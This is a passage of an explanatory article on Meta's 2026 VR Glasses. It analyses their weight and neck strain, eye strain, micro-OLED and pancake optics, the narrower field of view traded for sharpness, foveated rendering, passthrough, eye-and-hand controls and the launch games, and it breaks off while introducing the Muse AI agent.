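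The strain on the neck depends on both how heavy the load is and where it sits. Weight in front of the face tips the head forward, and the muscles at the back of the neck must pull against it. The turning force equals the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the neck joint. A 100-gram load 10 centimetres in front of the joint produces about 0.1 newton-metres, while 500 grams at the same distance produces about 0.5. A real Quest produces slightly less than 0.5 because part of its strap sits behind the joint.

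Chihara and Seo (2018) studied the effects of a headset's weight and where that weight sits in *Evaluation of physical workload affected by mass and center of mass of head-mounted display*. Twelve people wore test loads of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 kilograms, with the centre of the weight towards the front, middle or back. Chihara and Seo calculated the turning forces on the neck and lower back in four postures, including looking up and looking down. The effect of the weight's position depended strongly on posture.

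Even the lightest load in the experiment was eight times as heavy as the VR Glasses, so the results do not show how much a person gains by going from 515 grams to 100. They do suggest that the benefit will depend on the activity. Looking down at a desk strains the neck more than leaning back to watch a film, so the lighter device should help more at a desk.

The best-known study of long sessions is *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, by Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022). Sixteen people worked in VR for five days, eight hours a day, and spent another week doing similar work at an ordinary desk. The headset was a Quest 2, which weighs about 500 grams. Biener and colleagues deliberately gave participants a virtual version of a normal desktop rather than the best setup VR could offer.

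The participants rated VR worse on most measures. They reported a 35% higher workload and 48% more eye strain than at the desk. Two other people dropped out on the first day in VR because of migraine, nausea and anxiety. Those who stayed showed some signs of getting used to the headset during the week.

In a second paper, *Hold Tight* (2024), Biener, Farzinnejad and colleagues analysed 559 hours of video from the study. Participants adjusted the headset and sometimes held it up with their hands, but by the fifth day they adjusted it 46% less often and held it up 42% less often. The headset also interfered with eating and drinking.

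These are the problems that the VR Glasses seem most likely to reduce. Few people would need to support a 100-gram pair of glasses with their hands, and the open space below the lenses should make it easier to find a cup. But the study had few participants and tested only one type of headset, so it cannot separate the effects of weight from those of a blurry picture or an awkward virtual desktop. The glasses' sharper displays might also reduce some of the eye strain.

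### Eye strain and nausea

Some eye strain comes from the way VR lenses work. When people look at a nearby object in real life, their eyes turn inwards and focus closer. In a VR device, their eyes still turn inwards for a nearby virtual object, but the lenses make them focus on the whole picture at one fixed distance, usually a metre or two away. Vision researchers call this mismatch the vergence-accommodation conflict.

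In *Vergence–accommodation conflicts hinder visual performance and cause visual fatigue* (2008), Hoffman, Girshick and colleagues built a display that could show images at several focal distances to compare viewing with and without the conflict. When the vergence and focal distances matched, people recognised 3D shapes faster and felt less tired and uncomfortable. The conflict therefore causes some fatigue however light the device is.

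The size of the conflict depends on how far away the virtual object appears to be. Opticians measure focus in dioptres, which equal one divided by the distance in metres. Suppose the fixed focal distance is 1.5 metres, or 0.67 dioptres. A virtual cinema screen five metres away is at 0.2 dioptres, a difference of about 0.5. An object 40 centimetres away is at 2.5 dioptres, a difference of more than 1.8. A virtual monitor 1.5 metres away would produce almost no conflict.

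Films and virtual monitors should therefore be easier on the eyes than games that involve looking at things up close, although a 3D film can also make objects appear to come out of the screen. Even without the conflict, hours of reading can tire the eyes, as it does at an ordinary computer.

Nausea often begins when the eyes see movement that the inner ear does not feel, such as when a seated player drives a virtual car. Taking 400 grams off the head does not change that mismatch. The open sides may help a little, because the wearer can see part of the real room, which stays still, but attaching the light blockers would remove that benefit. A person who feels sick within ten minutes on a Quest has little reason to expect that lower weight alone will let them play the same game for an hour.

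## A sharper picture in a narrower view

The small displays and lenses that help keep the glasses light also produce a sharper picture than a Quest 3's, with deeper blacks, but it covers only about half as much of the wearer's view. Heaney compared the two devices' main specifications at the announcement.

| | Meta VR Glasses | Quest 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Display type | Micro-OLED | LCD |
| Pixels per eye | 2412 × 2288 | 2064 × 2208 |
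| Field of view, across × up | 70° × 66° | About 110° × 96° |
| Quoted sharpness | 37 PPD | 25 PPD |
| Passthrough sharpness | 26 PPD | 18 PPD |

### Micro-OLED displays

An LCD has a light behind the whole panel and tiny shutters that block it wherever the scene is dark. The shutters leak a little, so black looks dark grey, which is easy to notice in VR when a night scene fills the view. In an OLED display, each pixel makes its own light and switches off to show black. According to Heaney, Meta had used only LCDs in its headsets since the first Quest.

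Micro-OLED makers build pixels on a silicon wafer, like a computer chip, instead of the glass or plastic used for phone screens. Silicon allows much finer wiring and pixels only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, so more than 2,400 of them fit across a panel small enough for glasses. But silicon is expensive, so the panels are usually only an inch or so from corner to corner.

The displays refresh 120 times a second. This suits films as well as games, because each frame of an ordinary 24-frame-per-second film can stay on screen for exactly five refreshes.

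### Why thin lenses narrow the view

A pancake lens contains a half-mirror and a reflective polariser, a film that reflects light of one polarisation and lets the other through. Light from the display passes through the half-mirror, then the polariser reflects it back and the half-mirror reflects it forwards. By then its polarisation has changed, so it passes through the polariser to the eye.

At best, about an eighth of the display's light reaches the eye. The half-mirror passes half of the light the first time and reflects half of the remainder the second time, leaving a quarter. OLED light is also unpolarised, and polarising it removes another half. A pancake lens therefore needs a very bright panel. The panels in the glasses seem bright enough indoors, since Android Central found them "incredibly bright and crisp".

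The lens also has to be wide enough to fill the view. If the eye is 18 millimetres behind it, a 70-degree view needs a lens about 25 millimetres wide, and a 110-degree view needs one about 51 millimetres wide. A lens of the same shape but twice the width has eight times the volume, which matters a great deal in a 100-gram device. Designers can use a smaller lens if they put it closer to the eye, but that leaves less room for eyelashes and prescription inserts.

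A wide view also needs a larger panel or a lens that magnifies more. A larger panel adds cost and bulk, while stronger magnification spreads the pixels more thinly and makes it harder to keep the edges of the picture sharp.

Thin optics can give a wide view, at least in a laboratory. Road to VR's *Meta Researchers Reveal Compact Ultra-wide Field-of-View VR & MR Headsets* (2025) described two compact, goggle-like Meta prototypes that used strongly curved reflective polarisers to reach 180-degree views. But UploadVR pointed out that a wider view still means drawing far more of the scene, with the extra computing and heat that Andrew Bosworth has called a dealbreaker. In the VR Glasses, most of that heat would be in the puck rather than on the face, but the puck's battery is limited.

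### How much view Meta traded for sharpness

Android Central described the narrower view as the "trick" that made the picture so clear. The trade is easiest to see in terms of solid angle, which measures how much of a person's surroundings a picture covers, in units called steradians. For a rectangular view that is *a* degrees across and *b* degrees up, the solid angle is:

4 arcsin(sin(*a*/2) × sin(*b*/2))

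This gives 1.27 steradians for the glasses and 2.62 for the Quest 3, so the glasses' picture covers about 49% as much. The glasses fill about a tenth of the complete sphere around the wearer (12.57 steradians), and the Quest 3 fills about a fifth.

"About half" is a safe summary, but the published angles are approximate. Road to VR put the Quest 3's width at around 100 degrees instead of 110, which raises the share to 52%. Wearers also see less of the picture if the shape of their face puts their eyes farther from the lenses.

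Each eye's panel in the glasses has 5.5 million pixels, 21% more than the Quest 3's 4.6 million. These pixels cover a view with half the area of the Quest 3's, so each patch of the view has about 2.5 times as many pixels, or about 1.6 times as many along each line. Most of this gain comes from the narrower view. Stretched over the Quest 3's view, the same panels would give only about 10% more pixels along each line than the Quest 3 does.

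Android Central gave the field of view as 85 degrees, only 25 degrees narrower than the Quest 3's. The 85-degree figure is probably diagonal, since Heaney lists 87 degrees from corner to corner, while the Quest 3's 110 degrees is horizontal. The comparison therefore understates the difference, which is 40 degrees when both are measured horizontally.

### What 37 pixels per degree means

Dividing the panel's width of 2412 pixels by 70 degrees gives 34.5 PPD, not 37, and the same calculation for height gives 34.7. At 37 PPD throughout, the panel would fill only 65 degrees horizontally.

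The 37 PPD figure most likely describes the centre of the picture. VR lenses usually magnify the edges more than the middle, so the pixels appear closest together in the middle, where people look most. The Quest 3 shows a larger gap between its quoted figure of 25 PPD and its average across the view, which is about 19.

PPD can also vary with the direction of measurement. Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses have 600 × 600 pixels, a 20-degree field of view and 42 PPD, according to Road to VR's *Meta Unveils Ray-Ban Smart Glasses with Display, Launching for $800 This Month* (2025). The 20 degrees must be the diagonal, because dividing the roughly 849 pixels from corner to corner by 20 gives 42, while dividing the 600-pixel width by 20 gives only 30. The same diagonal calculation for the VR Glasses gives 38 PPD, slightly above Meta's figure.

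A difference of a few pixels per degree (PPD) is hard to see, but it can change which headset ranks as sharper. Mehta (2026), in *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro*, wrote that the glasses are sharper than the Vision Pro. Android Central gave the Vision Pro about 34 PPD and the Quest 3 only 20. That Quest 3 figure is close to an average across the view and well below the 25 usually quoted for the centre. If the Vision Pro figure is also an average, the glasses and the Vision Pro are about equally sharp. Pero, who had not used Apple's headset extensively, thought the glasses' display was "on par with the Vision Pro".

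Meta also calls the picture a "5K Infinite Display", as Takahashi reported. The label fits only if the widths of both panels are added, which makes 4,824 pixels. Adding them is generous, because the two eyes see mostly the same scene from slightly different positions, so the second panel gives the wearer depth but doesn't make the picture twice as wide. Mehta wrote "5K resolution per eye", which would be twice the real figure.

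Someone with 20/20 vision can make out details about one sixtieth of a degree across, so a display needs roughly 60 pixels per degree (PPD) to match their eyesight. At 37 PPD, the glasses show about as much detail as a person with 20/32 vision can see, compared with about 20/48 for the Quest 3. The picture is much sharper than the Quest 3's, but someone with good eyesight should still be able to tell it from real life.

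Even 60 PPD may be too low a target. Researchers from Cambridge and Meta measured an average limit of 94 PPD for black-and-white patterns in the centre of human vision (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, *Resolution limit of the eye*, 2025; reported by UploadVR, November 2025). The limits for colour detail were lower, down to 53 PPD for yellow and violet.

The glasses' 37 PPD is close to that of an ordinary office monitor. A 24-inch full-HD screen viewed from 60 centimetres has about 38 PPD at its centre. Text on a virtual monitor will look somewhat softer, because the device redraws the virtual screen at a slightly different angle whenever the head moves, and the letters no longer line up with the pixels. Jewiss blamed low PPD for the soft text in older headsets, which could cause a headache after an hour of reading. The glasses should be much better for reading, though people used to a 4K monitor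 or a recent laptop will notice that text is less sharp.

The glasses cannot show all the detail in a 4K film, but they show considerably more of it than a Quest 3 does. A virtual screen that spans 50 degrees of the view is about 1,850 pixels across in the glasses, or roughly full HD. On a Quest 3, the same screen is about 1,250 pixels across, close to the older 720p standard.

### From a cinema seat to a game

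A cinema screen 12 metres wide fills about 44 degrees of view for someone sitting 15 metres away. For it to fill 70 degrees, they would have to sit less than nine metres away. A 65-inch television fills about 32 degrees from two and a half metres. The glasses can therefore show a screen that looks bigger than most people's televisions and as wide as a cinema screen from a good seat.

The field of view is more than tall enough for IMAX Enhanced films, which can use a picture 1.9 times as wide as it is tall. At 60 degrees across, that picture would be only 34 degrees high. The glasses can show the IMAX shape, but they can't reproduce the effect of sitting near the front of a large IMAX cinema, where the screen extends beyond 70 degrees.

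A screen that fits the view can still lose an edge when the wearer turns their head. A 50-degree screen leaves ten degrees on each side in the glasses, and turning further than that cuts off one edge of the film. The Quest 3 leaves about 30 degrees on each side. Someone who sits still will rarely notice the difference, but three virtual monitors side by side will require more head-turning than on a Quest.

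Fully virtual scenes are harder because they have no natural edge. People see about 200 degrees from side to side with both eyes, so the glasses cover around a third of the width of normal vision and the Quest 3 just over half. Binoculars typically show a circle that looks 50 to 65 degrees wide, so the enthusiasts' comparison was a mild exaggeration. Skarredghost, who passed on the comparison, had not tried the glasses but had used a similar design by the Chinese company Gravity XR.

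Nearly every headset since the early years of modern VR has had a field of view between 90 and 110 degrees, according to *Field of view and presence*, an article that the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR) reprinted from UploadVR. Some specialist headsets reach about 130 or 150 degrees, but they are bulky, distort the image or are very expensive. The article criticized manufacturers for neglecting field of view, which left VR sharper "but not more immersive". The VR Glasses go much further in favoring sharpness over field of view.

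Research supports the complaint. In *Effects of Field of View on Presence, Enjoyment, Memory, and Simulator Sickness in a Virtual Environment*, Lin, Duh and colleagues (2002) tested views of 60, 100, 140 and 180 degrees in a driving simulator. Participants felt more present in the virtual place as the view widened, though the effect levelled off beyond 140 degrees. The two narrowest settings are close to the views of the glasses and the Quest 3, which suggests that the Quest 3's extra width does increase presence. But the study was small and used projection screens, so it cannot show how much less present wearers of the glasses feel.

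In *How Immersive Is Enough?* (2016), Cummings and Bailenson combined the results of 83 studies of what makes people feel present. A wider view, better tracking of the user's movements and a separate picture for each eye had more effect than better image quality. The glasses still have good tracking and 3D pictures, which may be why Pero felt the demonstration was real VR. But giving up width for sharpness is a poor choice if the aim is to make people feel present.

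A narrow view can reduce nausea. In the driving-simulator study, both sickness and presence increased as the view widened. In *Combating VR Sickness Through Subtle Dynamic Field-of-View Modification*, Fernandes and Feiner (2016) used software to narrow the view while people moved through a virtual world. They found that this reduced sickness without lowering people's sense of presence. Their software widened the view again when people stopped moving, which the glasses cannot do.

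The games in Pero's demonstration were a mild test of the narrow view. In *Beat Saber*, the blocks come from straight ahead, and the streamed version of *Forza* is a flat game on a virtual screen. A shooting game with opponents on every side, or a flight simulator in which the pilot checks the wings, would show the effect of the missing 40 degrees more clearly.

### Foveated rendering, step by step

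Drawing 5.5 million pixels for each eye up to 120 times a second is a lot of work for a chip that runs on a pocket battery. Heaney credits the glasses' higher resolution in Quest apps partly to the new chip and partly to eye-tracked foveated rendering. The technique is named after the fovea, the small area at the centre of the retina that sees fine detail. Ten degrees from where someone is looking, they can make out only about a fifth as much detail.

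The process repeats continuously:

1. Four cameras inside the glasses film the wearer's eyes.
2. Software in the puck finds the pupils and works out where the wearer is looking, using the calibration from the start of the session.
3. The puck divides the picture into zones around that point.
4. It draws the central zone in full detail. Farther out, it calculates one colour for a block of several pixels instead of a separate colour for each.
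5. The glasses show the result, and when the eyes move, the detailed zone moves with them.

If the detailed zone were a circle 20 degrees wide, it would cover about 7.5% of the 70 × 66-degree view. If the puck drew everything else at a quarter of the pixel density, it would calculate about 31% of the pixels it would otherwise need. Its total work would fall by less, because it would still have to work out where every object is and run the rest of the game.

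The main risk is delay. Eyes jump several times a second, and if the detailed zone arrives late, the wearer briefly sees a blurred patch. Albert, Patney and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Latency Requirements for Foveated Rendering in Virtual Reality* and concluded that people could tolerate a total delay of 50 to 70 milliseconds, while 80 to 150 milliseconds noticeably limited how much detail a device could remove. Nearly all the delay comes from the cameras, the software and drawing the image. The cable adds almost nothing, because light covers a metre or so of fibre in a few billionths of a second.

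Pero noticed no lag in the eye tracking. The Quest 3 has no eye tracking, so it can only reduce detail near the edges of the lenses, and a wearer who looks to the side may see the blurred part.

Foveated rendering helps with games and other scenes that the puck has to draw, because it lets the chip make fuller use of the sharp display. It does little for films, which arrive as finished pictures, and it doesn't add pixels to the panel.

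### Passthrough

Passthrough looks less sharp than virtual objects because the cameras capture less detail than the displays can show. At 26 pixels per degree, it still shows any given patch of the room with about twice as many pixels as the Quest 3's passthrough, which has 18 pixels per degree. On a phone held 40 centimetres away, a lower-case letter about 1.5 millimetres high would be nearly six pixels tall in the glasses, compared with about four on a Quest 3. Six pixels are enough to read most letters, though not comfortably, and four are often too few.

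Video quality depends on more than the number of pixels. Small cameras produce grainy pictures in dim light and lose detail when a bright window and a dark corner are both in view. They also sit in a slightly different place from the wearer's eyes, so software has to adjust the picture, which can bend the edges of nearby objects. Meta has not given figures for any of this, and Pero did not comment on passthrough quality.

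### Open sides and light blockers

The open sides and bottom partly make up for the narrow view. A wearer can look down past the lenses and see a drink or a phone directly, sharply and without delay. They can also notice someone coming into the room.

If the wearer leaves the light blockers off, as Heaney suggested, the join between the passthrough video and the real room will still be visible. The displays can't get nearly as bright as a sunny room, so the video may look dimmer than the real walls around it, and its colours may differ a little. The video and the room should match more closely in the evening, when the room is darker.

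Room light also affects how films look. Micro-OLED pixels can switch off completely, but light from the side can reflect off the lenses and put a faint haze over black parts of the picture. Bright surroundings make the viewer's pupils shrink, so the film looks dimmer. A sunny window nearby could remove much of the benefit of the better displays.

The light blockers should restore the contrast. They leave a dark border around the picture, but this matters little for a film, since cinemas are also dark around the screen. At a desk, most people would probably do better without the blockers, so they can see the keyboard and the rest of the desk.

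Pero found that the glasses blocked less light than a Quest but "was still able to see everything clearly" in the dim demonstration room. Sunlight is a risk to both the picture and the hardware. Meta warns Quest owners to keep direct sun off the lenses because they can focus it onto the displays and damage them. Because the glasses have open sides, sun from behind the wearer might reach the lenses during use.

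Android Central thought the view felt narrower than a Quest's "but not as narrow as even the best smart glasses". For people who mainly want to watch films, smart glasses with clear lenses are a fairer comparison. Heaney compared the 87-degree diagonal field of view of Meta's glasses with 70 degrees for Xreal's Aura, see-through glasses that also connect to a puck, and noted that Meta's displays are fully opaque. Black objects in a film can therefore look black, whereas clear lenses let the room show through them.

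## Control by eyes and hands, and the games

The main box contains no controllers, so most owners will operate the glasses with their eyes and hands. The day after the keynote, Meta told developers that Touch Plus controllers would work with the glasses but that it expected most customers not to use them. Eye and hand control suits menus, films and slow games, but is less suited to many Quest games, whose developers could assume that every player was holding two controllers.

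### Look, then pinch

To press a virtual button, the wearer looks at it and pinches finger and thumb together. Software in the puck traces a line along the wearer's gaze into the virtual scene and selects the first item it meets. When the outward-facing cameras detect the pinch, the puck registers a click on that item. On other devices of this kind, holding the pinch while moving the hand scrolls a page or drags a window.

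The pinch is necessary because people look at many things they don't want to select. Robert Jacob, a computer scientist, called this the "Midas touch" problem in *What You Look At Is What You Get* (1990). If every glance counted as a command, the wearer could not read a menu without selecting items by accident. One solution is to make the wearer stare at a button for a moment, but this is slow. With a pinch, the wearer selects whatever they are looking at, so the hand can rest in their lap as long as the cameras can see it.

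The Quest 3 doesn't track the wearer's eyes, so the wearer aims at distant buttons with a ray that extends from the hand. Holding an arm up is tiring, and a one-degree wobble moves the far end of a two-metre ray by about 3.5 centimetres. Meta's new developer tools switch between gaze and hand pointing depending on the device, so one app can work on both kinds of device. Wearers can also touch nearby virtual objects directly.

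Eye trackers in headsets are commonly off by about a degree, or 2.6 centimetres on a virtual screen 1.5 metres away, so small buttons close together are easy to confuse. The eyes also often jump to the next thing before the fingers have closed, so the click lands in the wrong place.

### What a controller adds

Each Touch Plus controller has a thumbstick, a trigger, a grip button and two thumb buttons. A player can run with the left thumb while aiming with the right hand and firing with the right index finger. Bare hands have no obvious equivalent. A game can assign a different action to each finger's pinch, but players have to remember them, and the cameras have to distinguish them.

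Controllers also vibrate briefly when a sword hits something or a bowstring is tight. Players using bare hands have to rely on sound and pictures for these cues.

Hands must stay where the cameras can see them, too. Meta's *Troubleshooting and Limitations*, a help page for developers, says hands may look blurred or faded on a Quest because its cameras have a limited field of view, and advises keeping hands near the front of the headset. Reaching over a shoulder for an arrow or down to a hip for a pistol can take a hand out of view. One hand can also hide the other. A controller is easier to track when the cameras briefly lose sight of it because it has its own motion sensors.

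Some of these problems can't be fully fixed. Meta's *Hands Technology*, a design guide from March 2026, describes software that recognises the hand's position from camera images, and covers the method's inherent limitations and ways to reduce them. Both pages concern the Quest. The glasses may have better camera coverage, but they use the same basic method.

Bare hands allow some interactions that controllers don't. Meta's *How Hand Interactions Are Opening New Possibilities for VR Developers* gives examples such as snapping the fingers to make an object vanish, casting spells by gesture and conducting an orchestra. These examples come from games built around hands from the start, which is easier than adapting a game that already depends on ten buttons.

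### Speed and errors in experiments

For simple selection, a pinch is nearly as good as a button. In *Pinch, Click, or Dwell* (2021), Mutasim, Batmaz and Stuerzlinger had people in VR aim at targets with their eyes, then confirm by pinching, pressing a button or continuing to look. Pinching was a little slower than the button and caused a few more errors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Continuing to look produced the fewest errors but was significantly slower.

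Bare hands do worse than controllers when they also have to aim. Luong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Controllers or Bare Hands?*, asked people to select targets and trace paths by touching them in mid-air or by pointing a ray from a distance. With the ray, people were faster and more accurate when they held controllers. They also felt more in control and reported less physical effort. For direct touch, they preferred bare hands. In menus, the glasses avoid much of this difficulty because wearers aim with their eyes, but pointing a virtual gun is much closer to the ray task.

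Controllers also work better for picking things up, at least when compared with older hand tracking. In *Controller-Free Hand Tracking for Grab-and-Place Tasks in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2020), Masurovsky, Chojecki and colleagues had 32 people move virtual objects with Oculus Touch controllers and with two versions of a camera-based hand tracker. Participants performed better with the controllers and preferred them overall. The results did not support the common assumption that hand tracking feels more natural.

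Abdlkarim, Di Luca and colleagues (2023) measured hand tracking on the Quest 2 in *A methodological framework to assess the accuracy of virtual reality hand-tracking systems*. Tracked fingertip positions were off by an average of 1.1 centimetres, and the virtual hand lagged the real one by about 45 milliseconds. Neither error would spoil a card game, but a hand swinging at two metres a second travels nine centimetres in 45 milliseconds, enough to turn a hit into a miss unless the game predicts the movement or counts near misses as hits.

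All of these experiments used earlier devices, and hand tracking has improved since. So the differences between tasks are probably a better guide to how the glasses will perform than the exact figures.

### What reviewers thought of the controls

Bell, of Engadget, preferred using eyes and hands to using a controller. Pero found the eye and hand controls quick, while Stein thought they could be more accurate.

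Their enthusiasm fits the experiments, since opening apps and choosing films are the tasks in which pinching has the smallest disadvantage. Laboratory tests also miss the convenience of watching a film without having to find two controllers, check their batteries and put them down to pick up a drink. But the demonstrations could not show how often the device mistakes an ordinary movement for a command. People scratch their noses and gesture while they talk, and a few accidental pauses over an evening could become irritating.

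In *Every New Game & Update Announced For Meta VR Glasses*, games writer Tocchio (2026) called the absence of controllers from the main box "a bummer" and described the device as a mix of promise and compromise for gaming. Tocchio still thought the glasses solved nearly all the problems that had kept VR gaming from spreading, namely that headsets are too big, too heavy, bad for people's hair and silly to look at. By this argument, a headset that more people are willing to wear could matter more for gaming than one with better controls.

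### What works out of the box

Every Quest game will run on the glasses, according to Tocchio, but an owner may need to buy something before playing it.

| What the owner has | What they can play |
|---|---|
| The glasses and puck only | More than 75 games by hand at launch, by Meta's count |
| Touch Plus controllers as well | The rest of the Quest catalogue |
| A gamepad and an Xbox subscription as well | Hundreds of streamed Xbox games on a flat virtual screen |

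Seventy-five games is a respectable number for a new device, and more than most people will try. The count does not indicate how many are new, how long they last or how well the hand controls work. Many are probably existing Quest games with hand tracking added. Several developers made such updates in the weeks around Connect.

In the rhythm game *Synth Riders*, for example, players move their hands to meet notes that fly towards them. *Synth Riders Adds Hand Tracking Support On Quest 3* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the game's developer, Kluge Interactive, made the whole catalogue of more than 200 songs playable by hand in October, in preparation for the glasses. Kluge had already launched the game without controllers on the Vision Pro and Galaxy XR.

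An update to the basketball game *Just Hoops* improved its hand tracking during the week of Connect. Its developer, Realcast, worked on the update for a year with support from Meta, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Just Hoops 2.0 Update Emphasizes Hand Tracking & Accessibility*. Throwing with an empty hand is a natural gesture, though the player can't feel the ball.

The exercise app *Supernatural* will be "a day one title" for the glasses, with improved visuals, its developer has promised, according to *Supernatural Returns To Quest Next Month* (Storm, 2026). The app is due to launch on the Quest first, in October. Meta bought *Supernatural* and later stopped developing it, and the app then returned under an independent company, Supernatural Fitness. Exercise will also be a hard test of whether the 100-gram frame stays in place when the wearer sweats.

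The new games that Meta announced at Connect lean heavily towards puzzles, cards and management.

| Game | Type | Control | Date for the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Saber: Flux* | Rhythm | Hands, controllers optional | Spring 2027 |
| *Dragon Grove* | 3D matching puzzles | Mainly hands | With the device |
| *Tetris Effect: Mixed Realities* | Falling-block puzzles in the player's room | Hands | 2027 |
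| *Phoenix Wright: Ace Attorney – Dual Destinies VR* | Courtroom mystery | Hands and voice, or controllers | 2027 |
| *Two Point Hospital VR* | Hospital management | Hands | Not specified |
| *Cardmada* | Pirate card battles | Hands and eyes | Not specified |

All six games are also coming to the Quest 3. Johnson (2026), in *Cardmada Is A Pirate-Themed Tactical Card Battler Coming To Meta VR Glasses*, quoted a description of the game as "designed from the ground up for natural hand and eye interaction". Eye control may make *Cardmada* easier to play on the glasses. Most of the other games are the same on both devices, though the glasses are lighter and have a sharper picture.

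*Meta Connect 2026* noted that the line-up had no big-budget exclusive of the kind Meta used to include with a Quest. Games are therefore a weak reason to choose the glasses over a headset that costs less than half as much.

### Paying developers to drop the controller

Meta is still building the hand-controlled catalogue. On the second day of Connect, it announced a competition for Quest and VR Glasses apps, with $1 million in prizes split between 20 awards of up to $100,000 each. *Meta Launches $1 Million Competition For "Hands-First" Apps Ahead Of VR Glasses* (Luna, 2026) quotes the test every entry must pass: "can someone complete the entire experience without ever pairing a controller?" Developers had until 18 November to enter new apps or adapt old ones. Prizes reserved for new and adapted games total $300,000, and the rest of the money is for entertainment apps, productivity apps and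 awards open to several kinds of app.

According to Meta's post for developers, the app store will favour controller-free games when it shows titles to VR Glasses owners who have no controllers, which gives developers another reason not to require them. Meta recommends supporting play both with and without controllers to reach the most players across the glasses and the Quest. It also advises moving menus away from the edges of the picture, where the narrower view makes them harder to see.

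Meta is giving larger sums to outside studios. Chris Pruett, its director of games, said in November that the company had committed more than $120 million to third-party VR games in active development (Tocchio, 2026, *Meta Has Over $120M In Funding For Third-Party VR Games*). The figure covers VR games in general, so it does not show how many will work without controllers.

Meta's own studios used to make the big action games. In January 2026 Meta closed Twisted Pixel (*Deadpool VR*), Sanzaru (*Asgard's Wrath*) and Armature (the VR version of *Resident Evil 4*). It also laid off many people at Camouflaj (*Batman: Arkham Shadow*) and later announced that the team would stop making VR games. Outside studios may fill the gap, but they have good commercial reasons to make games that every owner of the glasses can play by hand.

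### Beat Saber without the controllers

*Beat Saber* is one of the most popular VR games, and Meta owns its developer, Beat Games. Players swing two swords to cut blocks in time with music. Each controller acts as a sword's handle and vibrates when the sword cuts a block, so the game is an obvious test of whether games designed for controllers can work without them.

Beat Games plans to release Flux, a new Beat Saber mode for hand tracking, in spring 2027. It will launch with 35 songs and optional controller support. Johnson (2026), in *Beat Saber's Biggest Update Ever Arrives Spring 2027*, listed full hand tracking as a separate part of the same update, and Tocchio wrote that players would be able to play the entire game without controllers. The update also includes a reworked campaign and rewards such as new swords.

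A separate mode is a sensible choice because the original levels demand fast wrist flicks in exact directions, which are hard for cameras to follow. If a camera takes 60 pictures a second, a hand moving at two metres a second travels more than three centimetres between pictures. In a new mode, Beat Games can design songs around movements the cameras see well. It would be more worrying for the glasses if players enjoyed the new mode but found the original levels unreliable, since those levels made the game popular.

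### Xbox games on a virtual screen

Xbox Cloud Gaming runs games on Microsoft's servers, which stream video to the player and receive the player's button presses. The service came to the Quest in December 2023 and shows ordinary games on a large flat screen in VR. Quest players need a Game Pass subscription and a standard gamepad, such as an Xbox controller, and will likely need both on the glasses too.

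The hundreds of streamed games are not hands-free, although Meta mentions them alongside the 75 that are. They may still be the best way to play demanding action games on the glasses, because the player has real buttons and thumbsticks and the flat screen fits inside the narrow view. The main technical drawback is the delay added by the round trip to the server, which matters more in a fighting game than in an adventure game.

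However, anyone with a television and the same subscription can already play many of these games. The glasses add a big private screen, which is most useful to someone who travels or shares a living room.

### Ace Attorney, a courtroom game for hands and voice

Of the games Meta announced, *Phoenix Wright: Ace Attorney – Dual Destinies VR* makes the most inventive use of having no controllers. AMATA Games is making it under licence from Capcom, the Japanese company that owns the series. Players investigate crime scenes and then defend clients in court as the lawyers Phoenix Wright, Apollo Justice and Athena Cykes.

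*Phoenix Wright Ace Attorney* is the first VR game in a series that began on Nintendo's Game Boy Advance in 2001 (Tocchio, 2026). The story comes from *Dual Destinies*, the fifth main game, which Capcom released for the Nintendo 3DS in 2013. Phoenix returns to the law after eight years away, at a time when lawyers care more about winning than about the truth. The game opens in a badly damaged courtroom.

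In the series' trials, a witness gives testimony one statement at a time, and the player looks for a statement that the evidence contradicts. In the VR version, players can point at the witness, present evidence with their hands and shout "Objection!" Nintendo DS versions of earlier games already let players shout into the console's microphone, but standing in the courtroom and pointing at the witness is new. Outside court, players can walk around crime scenes in 3D and examine objects by hand.

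This kind of game suits gesture and voice control well. The player usually has time to think, stays in one place and needs only a few actions, which are easy to tell apart. A delay of a tenth of a second would hardly matter. It also has a lot of text, so the sharper display should help. The main risk is a misread gesture, because the original game penalises players for presenting the wrong evidence. Asking players to confirm their choice before it counts would solve that, but would make the scene somewhat less dramatic.

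Shouting would disturb other people on a plane or in a flat with thin walls. Gematsu's *Phoenix Wright* (2026) reported that the game is also fully playable with controllers, but an owner without them will need the hand gestures to cover every action.

GamesRadar and fans waiting for a new main entry have criticized the announcement. The last one, *Spirit of Justice*, came out in 2016, and Capcom already reissued *Dual Destinies* in 2024 for the Switch, PlayStation 4, Xbox One and Windows, so people who only want the story can play it now on a device they probably own. But AMATA is making the VR version under licence, so it is little evidence about whether Capcom itself is making a seventh game. For someone who has never played *Dual Destinies*, or loves the series enough to replay it, pointing and shouting could be a good reason to choose the VR version.

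The game is a weaker reason to buy the glasses because it is also coming to the Quest, with the same voice and hand controls. It also has no release date more specific than 2027, so it may not be ready when the glasses go on sale in the spring.

### Whether action games survive

Fast games can work with hand control when the movement is the whole action, such as punching, hitting notes or throwing a ball. The player doesn't need to hold anything or press a button at the same time. *Synth Riders* and *Supernatural* are games of this kind, and Flux probably will be too.

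Shooters and large adventure games are harder to play without controllers. The player has to move through a world bigger than the living room, usually with a thumbstick, while both hands are busy with weapons. Developers can instead let players point at a spot to jump there, or grab the air and pull themselves along, but both methods take up a hand and interrupt the fight. Meta advises developers that controllers are often a better fit for gun-based games and movement through virtual worlds. This advice is especially credible because Meta wants developers to support hand control.

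One exception is the shooter *Mothergunship: Forge*, which added optional hand tracking on the Quest in October, along with a tutorial. The game detects whether the player is using hands or controllers and switches between them (Tocchio, 2026). Quest owners can try using their hands and go back to the controllers if they keep missing, but someone who bought only the glasses would have no controllers.

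The lack of controllers is a small problem for people who already own a Quest 3 or 3S, because they can pair the ones they have. Newcomers who mainly want action games will probably need to buy a set.

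## The Muse assistant, Hologram calls and the data they need

In addition to the planned eye and hand controls, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) lists voice as a way to control Meta's new smart glasses and VR goggles, though it does not separate the two devices. Voice matters most for an AI assistant, and Meta's newest one is Muse.

### How Muse works

Muse is an AI agent, which means it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent could, for example, open a restaurant's booking site and reserve a table. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026 on phones and the web in the United States.

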